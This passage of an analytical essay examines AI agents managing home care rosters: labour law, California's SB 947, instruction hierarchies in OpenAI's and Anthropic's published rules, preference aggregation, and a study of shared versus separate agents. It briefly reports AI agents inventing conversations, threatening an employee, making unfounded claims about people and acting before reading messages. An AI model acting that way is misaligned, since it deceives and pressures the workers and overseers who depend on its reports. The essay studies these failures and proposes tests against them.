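In the OECD survey, 67 per cent of American firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4 per cent of European firms. Stan attributes the difference to law. Similarly, 55 per cent of American firms monitored staff conversations and communications, compared with 6 per cent of European firms.

Laws on data and algorithms do not seem to explain the whole gap. Japan, like the United States, has neither the GDPR nor German-style works councils, yet only 8 per cent of Japanese firms monitored conversations. Ordinary employment law may be part of the answer. Most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason, so they can easily act on a software warning. Employers in Europe and Japan usually have to justify a dismissal, which is hard to do with a score nobody can explain. European managers may also be less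 willing to admit to practices that could be illegal, although that is unlikely to account for a sixteenfold difference.

If this explanation is right, a nurse's protection against unfair dismissal may limit what the software does as much as any rule about algorithms. It would help a carer less if her hours were cut but she wasn't dismissed.

### Cost, overlap and missing figures

American employers opposed SB 947 mainly because of its cost. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill's compliance costs and potential penalties. In June a coalition of business groups warned that any mistake could expose even the smallest employer to expensive litigation, and that the bill would discourage tools that might reduce bias. The California Hospital Association and LeadingAge California, which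 represents providers of care for older people, also opposed it.

Some of those objections fit the June version better than the final law. Suppose a home care agency disciplines ten carers a year mainly because of its software. Spending two hours reviewing each case, at $60 an hour, would cost $1,200 a year, which even a small agency could probably afford. The fear of litigation is more reasonable, because employers need good records to prove they reviewed a decision properly, and small agencies often don't keep them.

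Employers also complain that several laws cover the same decision. SB 947 partly deals with this by exempting a firm that follows its notice rules from similar rules in other state laws, except those of the privacy agency. In Europe, a platform that suspends a carer could have to explain the decision to her under the GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and eventually the AI Act. One combined notice would reduce the paperwork for everyone. But these laws may barely cover a roster that spreads a carer's five paid hours across five days, so the unions' complaint about gaps can also be right.

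Neither side can point to good before-and-after figures. The fines and court rulings don't show whether workers later had fewer injuries, steadier hours or fewer unfair warnings. Researchers could study how California's quota law affected injuries by using the yearly totals that OSHA publishes for individual workplaces. They could compare large Californian warehouses before and after 2022 with those in states without such a law, although the pandemic and the spread of robots would complicate the comparison.

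SB 947 offers a better opportunity for a before-and-after comparison, because employers have until July 2027 to record how many software-generated warnings their managers withdraw. If managers withdraw almost none either before or after that date, the software may be accurate or the reviews may be symbolic. Independent reviewers could find out which by taking a random sample of the warnings, talking to the workers and checking the repair logs.

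Because some European countries have been slower to adopt the new rules, researchers could also track account suspensions on care apps in Italy, which already has them, and in a country still drafting its law. To study rosters, they would need each carer's paid hours, unpaid gaps and changes made at less than a day's notice. Agencies' scheduling software already stores most of this data.

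## Can one AI manager serve employer, worker and patient at once?

Most of these rights suit software that produces a score or a roster. An AI manager built on a language model can also hold a conversation. It can read a carer's message, ask what she needs, look up who else is free, propose a swap to a colleague and write to the client about the change. Engineers call a language model that takes a series of steps like this an agent, and the programs it uses, such as a roster optimiser or a phone system, its tools.

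An agent could fix some faults of older software. It can help nurses negotiate a day off at any hour. It can also explain a refusal in plain words, whereas the Toronto scheduling tool gave a code.

The employer also sets goals differently, giving an agent an instruction such as "avoid overtime" instead of the numerical weight used in a scheduling program. Nobody knows in advance how much the agent will give up to avoid an hour of overtime. A tester could find out by giving it the same roster problem many times, each time raising the overtime needed to keep a client with her usual carer. If the agent accepts 20 minutes but not 25, it behaves as if avoiding one unfamiliar visit is worth between 20 and 25 minutes of overtime. A new version of the model could change that threshold without anyone deciding to change it.

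At ECH, the Australian provider with the Copilot rescheduling tool, human schedulers still fill the gaps, so the tool only assists a manager. An agent in Anthropic's Project Vend (2025) had more authority. It ran a small office shop for about a month and could ask staff at a partner company, Andon Labs, to restock it. It invented a conversation about restocking with a person who didn't exist, and when an employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Models have improved a lot since then, but an agent can tell a carer that a colleague has agreed to a swap when nobody has asked the colleague, a risk that a roster optimiser doesn't have.

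### Whose instructions win

An agent that takes instructions from several people needs a rule for when those instructions conflict, and the companies that make the models have published theirs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out five levels of authority. At the top are root rules, which only OpenAI can set and nobody can override. Below them, in order, are OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from the developer (the business that builds the application), instructions from the user, and guidelines that the developer or user can override.

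OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

If a home care agency sets up the agent, the agency is the developer and a carer who messages the agent is a user. The agency's instruction to avoid overtime therefore outranks the carer's request for a shift swap that requires overtime. In the 2025 version, OpenAI justified the freedom it gives developers by arguing that a business that restricts its users too tightly should lose ground to its rivals. That may hold for a shopping assistant, which annoyed customers can abandon, but a carer can't choose another scheduling agent without changing jobs.

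Anthropic has a similar order for its Claude models. It gives the business deploying Claude, which it calls an operator, a lot of control within Anthropic's guidelines and a set of hard constraints. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests. When a human life is at risk, Claude must "always refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information", according to *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*.

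In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct intended to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). This would help a client if the rules include how many carers she needs. But the employer, the carer and the client are all human, so putting humans in control doesn't settle which of them the model should follow.

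Someone who never deployed the agent has a weaker position, and someone who never writes to it has the weakest. Under OpenAI's levels, the people around one home visit would stand like this:

| Person | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that sets up the agent | Developer | Its instructions override the carer's |
| Carer who messages the agent | User | Her request counts unless it conflicts with the agency's instructions |
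| Colleague whose shift changes, but who never writes | None | She has given no instruction for the agent to follow |
| Client whose phone call reaches the agent as a transcript | No authority, unless the agency grants it | The agent can use what she said as information but needn't do what she asked |

The client's interests still carry some weight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists care as one of OpenAI's values and says it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Anthropic likewise distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude acts on from those whose interests it should only weigh. But considering the client's interests does not give her any power to refuse. The agency could give her some by instructing the AI agent to treat her care plan as binding.

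The levels also work poorly when two users disagree. In OpenAI's 2025 version, a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict. If a carer and a client shared a group chat and the agent applied this rule literally, it would follow whichever of them wrote last.

### A carer asks to drop a two-person visit

Suppose Ana messages the agent at 3 pm, asking to drop her 6 pm visit to Mr Hughes because her son is ill. Mr Hughes's care plan requires two people to move him from chair to bed with a hoist, and Ana's colleague Beth is due there too. The agency has told the agent to avoid overtime and not to mention short staffing. The agent has four options, which the agency, Ana and Mr Hughes might score out of ten as follows.

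| Option | Employer | Ana | Mr Hughes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse Ana's request | 9 | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Send Beth alone at six | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Pay a third carer an hour's overtime | 6 | 9 | 9 | 24 |
| Move the visit to eight, when two carers are free | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

An agent that follows its instructions to the letter rules out overtime. It might then send Beth alone, which breaks neither instruction and saves an hour's pay. Current models should do better, because OpenAI asks them to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and no sensible agency wants a client to be dropped. In 2025, OpenAI's root rules also told models to avoid causing direct physical harm, although Mowshowitz notes that the new version puts less emphasis on this.

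A more sensible obedient agent would therefore refuse Ana or move the visit, though this would save the agency very little. If carers earn $25 an hour and overtime pays time and a half, the third carer costs $37.50, but the agency no longer pays Ana $25 for the visit, so the extra cost is $12.50.

The instruction about short staffing is harder to judge because it could mean keeping staffing levels confidential or misleading people about them. The agent can decline to discuss staffing levels, but it can't honestly tell Ana that nobody is able to cover when somebody is, at the overtime rate. It also shouldn't let Beth arrive expecting a second carer. It can tell her, "Only one carer is confirmed for six, so please don't start the lift," without revealing anything about the agency's vacancies.

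OpenAI promises people easy access to safety-critical information, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other businesses to do the same but doesn't require it, so the promise may not cover an agency's rostering app. Anthropic's rule covers risks to life, which could include a fall from a hoist but probably not Beth's strained back.

Now suppose the agent must meet a fixed minimum of two people at every two-person lift. It cannot send Beth alone, but it can still refuse Ana, leave Mr Hughes in his chair for two more hours, or use overtime. A one-hour limit on delays would rule out the later visit, and a right to leave for a sick child would rule out refusing Ana. Overtime would then be the only option left, and the agent would have to set aside the agency's instruction.

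On a night when no third carer is free, no option would meet all the minimums. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. Inaction would leave Mr Hughes in his chair, so the agent would have to ring a manager who can go herself or find someone from another agency.

An agent that adds up the three scores with equal weight picks overtime, with 24 points. If the employer's weight is more than twice that of each of the others, sending Beth alone gets the highest total. The table also leaves Beth out, although she would be doing the lifting. If the agent applies the two-person minimum first, it picks overtime until the employer's weight exceeds three times theirs, and then it refuses Ana instead. As I see it, the minimum keeps Mr Hughes safe at any weight, and the scores determine who gives up an evening or $12.50.

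OpenAI's current rules don't allow an agent to do this weighing on its own initiative. Under these rules, models should warn people about consequences they may have overlooked but shouldn't replace a person's instruction with their own view of what that person really wants. An agent built on such a model would weigh Ana's evening against the agency's overtime bill only if the agency told it to.

### Finding out what each person wants

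The scores in the table are invented, and a real agent would have to learn them from people who have reasons to misreport them. If the employer scored overtime at 1 instead of 6, that option's total would fall to 19. With the lone lift ruled out, the agent would then move the visit to eight, which the employer prefers.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied this problem mathematically in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In a basic assistance game, a robot acts for one person, its principal, without knowing at first what she values. When several principals want different things, each may gain by misleading the robot. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows how hard this is to avoid. If a procedure doesn't use chance, allows three or more outcomes and lets no single person dictate the result, then someone's best choice will sometimes depend on what the others do.

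One way to discourage people from misrepresenting what they want is to make them give up something to do it. In the game that Fickinger and colleagues analysed, people first choose for themselves, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Anyone who wants to mislead the robot must first make choices that are worse for themselves.

Suppose a carer picks her own visits for the first few weeks of a 12-week period, and the agent assigns them afterwards. She doesn't much mind evenings, but if she seems to hate them, the agent will later give her popular morning visits, which are worth an extra $20 a week to her. To seem to hate evenings, she has to turn down evening work while she is choosing, which costs her $40 a week. If she chooses for three weeks, pretending loses her $120 and gains her $180 over the remaining nine. If she chooses for four weeks, the loss and the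 gain are both $160, and if she chooses for longer, she does better by being honest.

In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) showed that people's work reveals their preferences truthfully if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. This avoids the problem posed by Gibbard's theorem, but only in a setting that is a poor match for home care. Clients don't spend a month choosing their own visits before the agent takes over. A carer may accept every evening shift because she needs the money, and an agent that infers she likes evenings will give her more of them.

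*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Conitzer and colleagues, argues that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, should inform whose feedback developers use and how they combine it. Developers commonly train a model by having people judge sample replies, then steering it towards replies that a scoring function predicts those people would like. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys cases where such methods provably violate reasonable conditions for combining preferences.

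The outcome of even a sound rule depends on who judges. Suppose seven office managers, two carers and a client's daughter choose between two replies to Ana. If the managers all prefer "No cover is available" and the other three prefer an offer of paid cover, the first reply wins seven to three. If each group had one vote instead, the offer would win two to one.

### One shared agent or one each?

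Ana, Mr Hughes and the agency could instead each have their own AI agent, and the three agents could negotiate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of this kind with a single agent serving every user, across 77 simulated scenarios and five language models.

The closest of their four settings to care is a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients call during the morning, and fitting one in means moving a routine appointment. An attempt succeeded only if the urgent patient got a booking by the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one. These are the success rates when the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls:

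| Model | One shared agent | Separate agents that could message each other |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |

When patients gave all the facts in one call, the gap shrank to four points or less for three of the models. Scattered information is normal in home care, where a daughter rings the office, a carer writes a note and a hospital sends a discharge letter.

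But in 80 per cent of the scattered cases that the Opus 5 team missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end and still hadn't got the patient booked in time. The separate agents' success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on news from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The shared agent scored 84.3 per cent without those instructions, but might also have improved with them.

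In another setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The shared agent met the request about twice as often as the teams of agents did. In the teams, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request, but it often ordered before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with ordering blocked while messages were unread, Opus 5 met the request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without the block. A roster system could use the same block, so that no agent confirms a change to Mr Hughes's visit before reading Beth's message.

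Separate agents also made unfounded claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' attempts. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models used in those teams, judged the claims, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

The results favour a shared agent for coordination, but they provide little evidence on whether it would be fair to a carer. The users in these simulations were equals. None employed another, wrote the shared agent's instructions or could tell it to keep something from the others. A shared agent in home care would also collect everyone's private reasons in a system the employer controls, whereas Ana's own agent could ask for the evening off without giving her reason.

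### What to require of an AI manager

Developers already test whether models follow written rules. OpenAI has released a set of tests based on its Model Spec and reports that GPT-5 and later models follow the document more consistently than earlier ones. A good score shows that a model follows OpenAI's order of authority. An agency, a union or a payer would need other tests to check whether that order treats a carer fairly, and could run them before the agent manages anyone.

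| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Disclosed goals | Carers and clients can read the employer's instructions, and an auditor checks that they match the ones in use |
| Minimums that no instruction can lower | A tester posing as the employer orders a lone carer to a two-person lift, in 300 different ways |
| Honest answers | Testers ask why a request failed and compare the agent's answers with the roster data |
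| A person with authority to overrule | Testers call at night and at weekends, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can change the roster |
| Logs open to all sides | A carer and a client each ask for the record of a decision about them |
| Outcomes for each group | The agency reports refused requests, unpaid gaps, late visits and lone lifts separately |

Disclosure would change some instructions by itself. An agency is unlikely to write "do not mention short staffing" if its carers can read it.

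Testing alone isn't enough for the minimums. If an agent refuses all 300 test orders to send a lone carer, its true failure rate on similar orders is probably below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, an agency whose agent handles 50 such orders a week could still send someone alone about once a fortnight. The roster program should therefore enforce the two-person rule as a hard constraint and reject any roster that breaks it, even if the agent has approved it.

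The agent's honesty also needs checking once it is in use. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's latest rules require a model to answer questions about how it used someone's information fully and correctly. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the rules completely. A log could help by linking each claim the agent makes about a person to its source. If the agent tells Ana that Beth has agreed to a swap, the log should contain Beth's message.

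Opening the logs to everyone would reveal Ana's son's illness and Mr Hughes's medical needs. KIberblick describes an example from OpenAI's rules in which a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not mention this in a message to her colleagues. Carers and clients could instead see only the parts of the logs that concern them, while an auditor chosen jointly by the employer and the union could see all of them.

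### Can the agent be neutral if the employer pays?

A union could accept all these requirements and still object that the agent works for whoever pays for it. The employer chooses the supplier, writes the instructions and can replace an agent that approves too much overtime. If one product approves 40 hours of overtime a week and a rival approves ten, then at $12.50 an hour the rival saves the agency $375 a week. Suppliers would then have a reason to build agents that lean towards the employer, even if no employer asked for one.

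Developers' promises don't remove this pressure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising its models' answers for users' benefit, not for revenue. But that commitment concerns OpenAI's own revenue and doesn't prevent a home care agency from telling its AI agent to protect the agency's margin.

The objection is weaker against the minimums. A hoist rule works without a neutral agent, as long as somebody other than the employer sets it and checks it. A payer could do this by refusing to buy visits from agencies whose agents fail the tests. But the payer also wants cheap care, so it may set the minimums low or refuse to fund the overtime they require.

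The objection is much stronger for decisions above the minimums, such as who works on Friday or whether Ana's evening is worth $12.50. The employer's instructions will usually settle these under the current order of authority. A fund run jointly by employers and unions could pay for the agent and write its instructions, or a union could give its members their own agent and accept some loss of coordination. Until such an arrangement exists, the agency should at least tell carers that the agent works for the agency, so that Ana can decide how much to tell it about her son.
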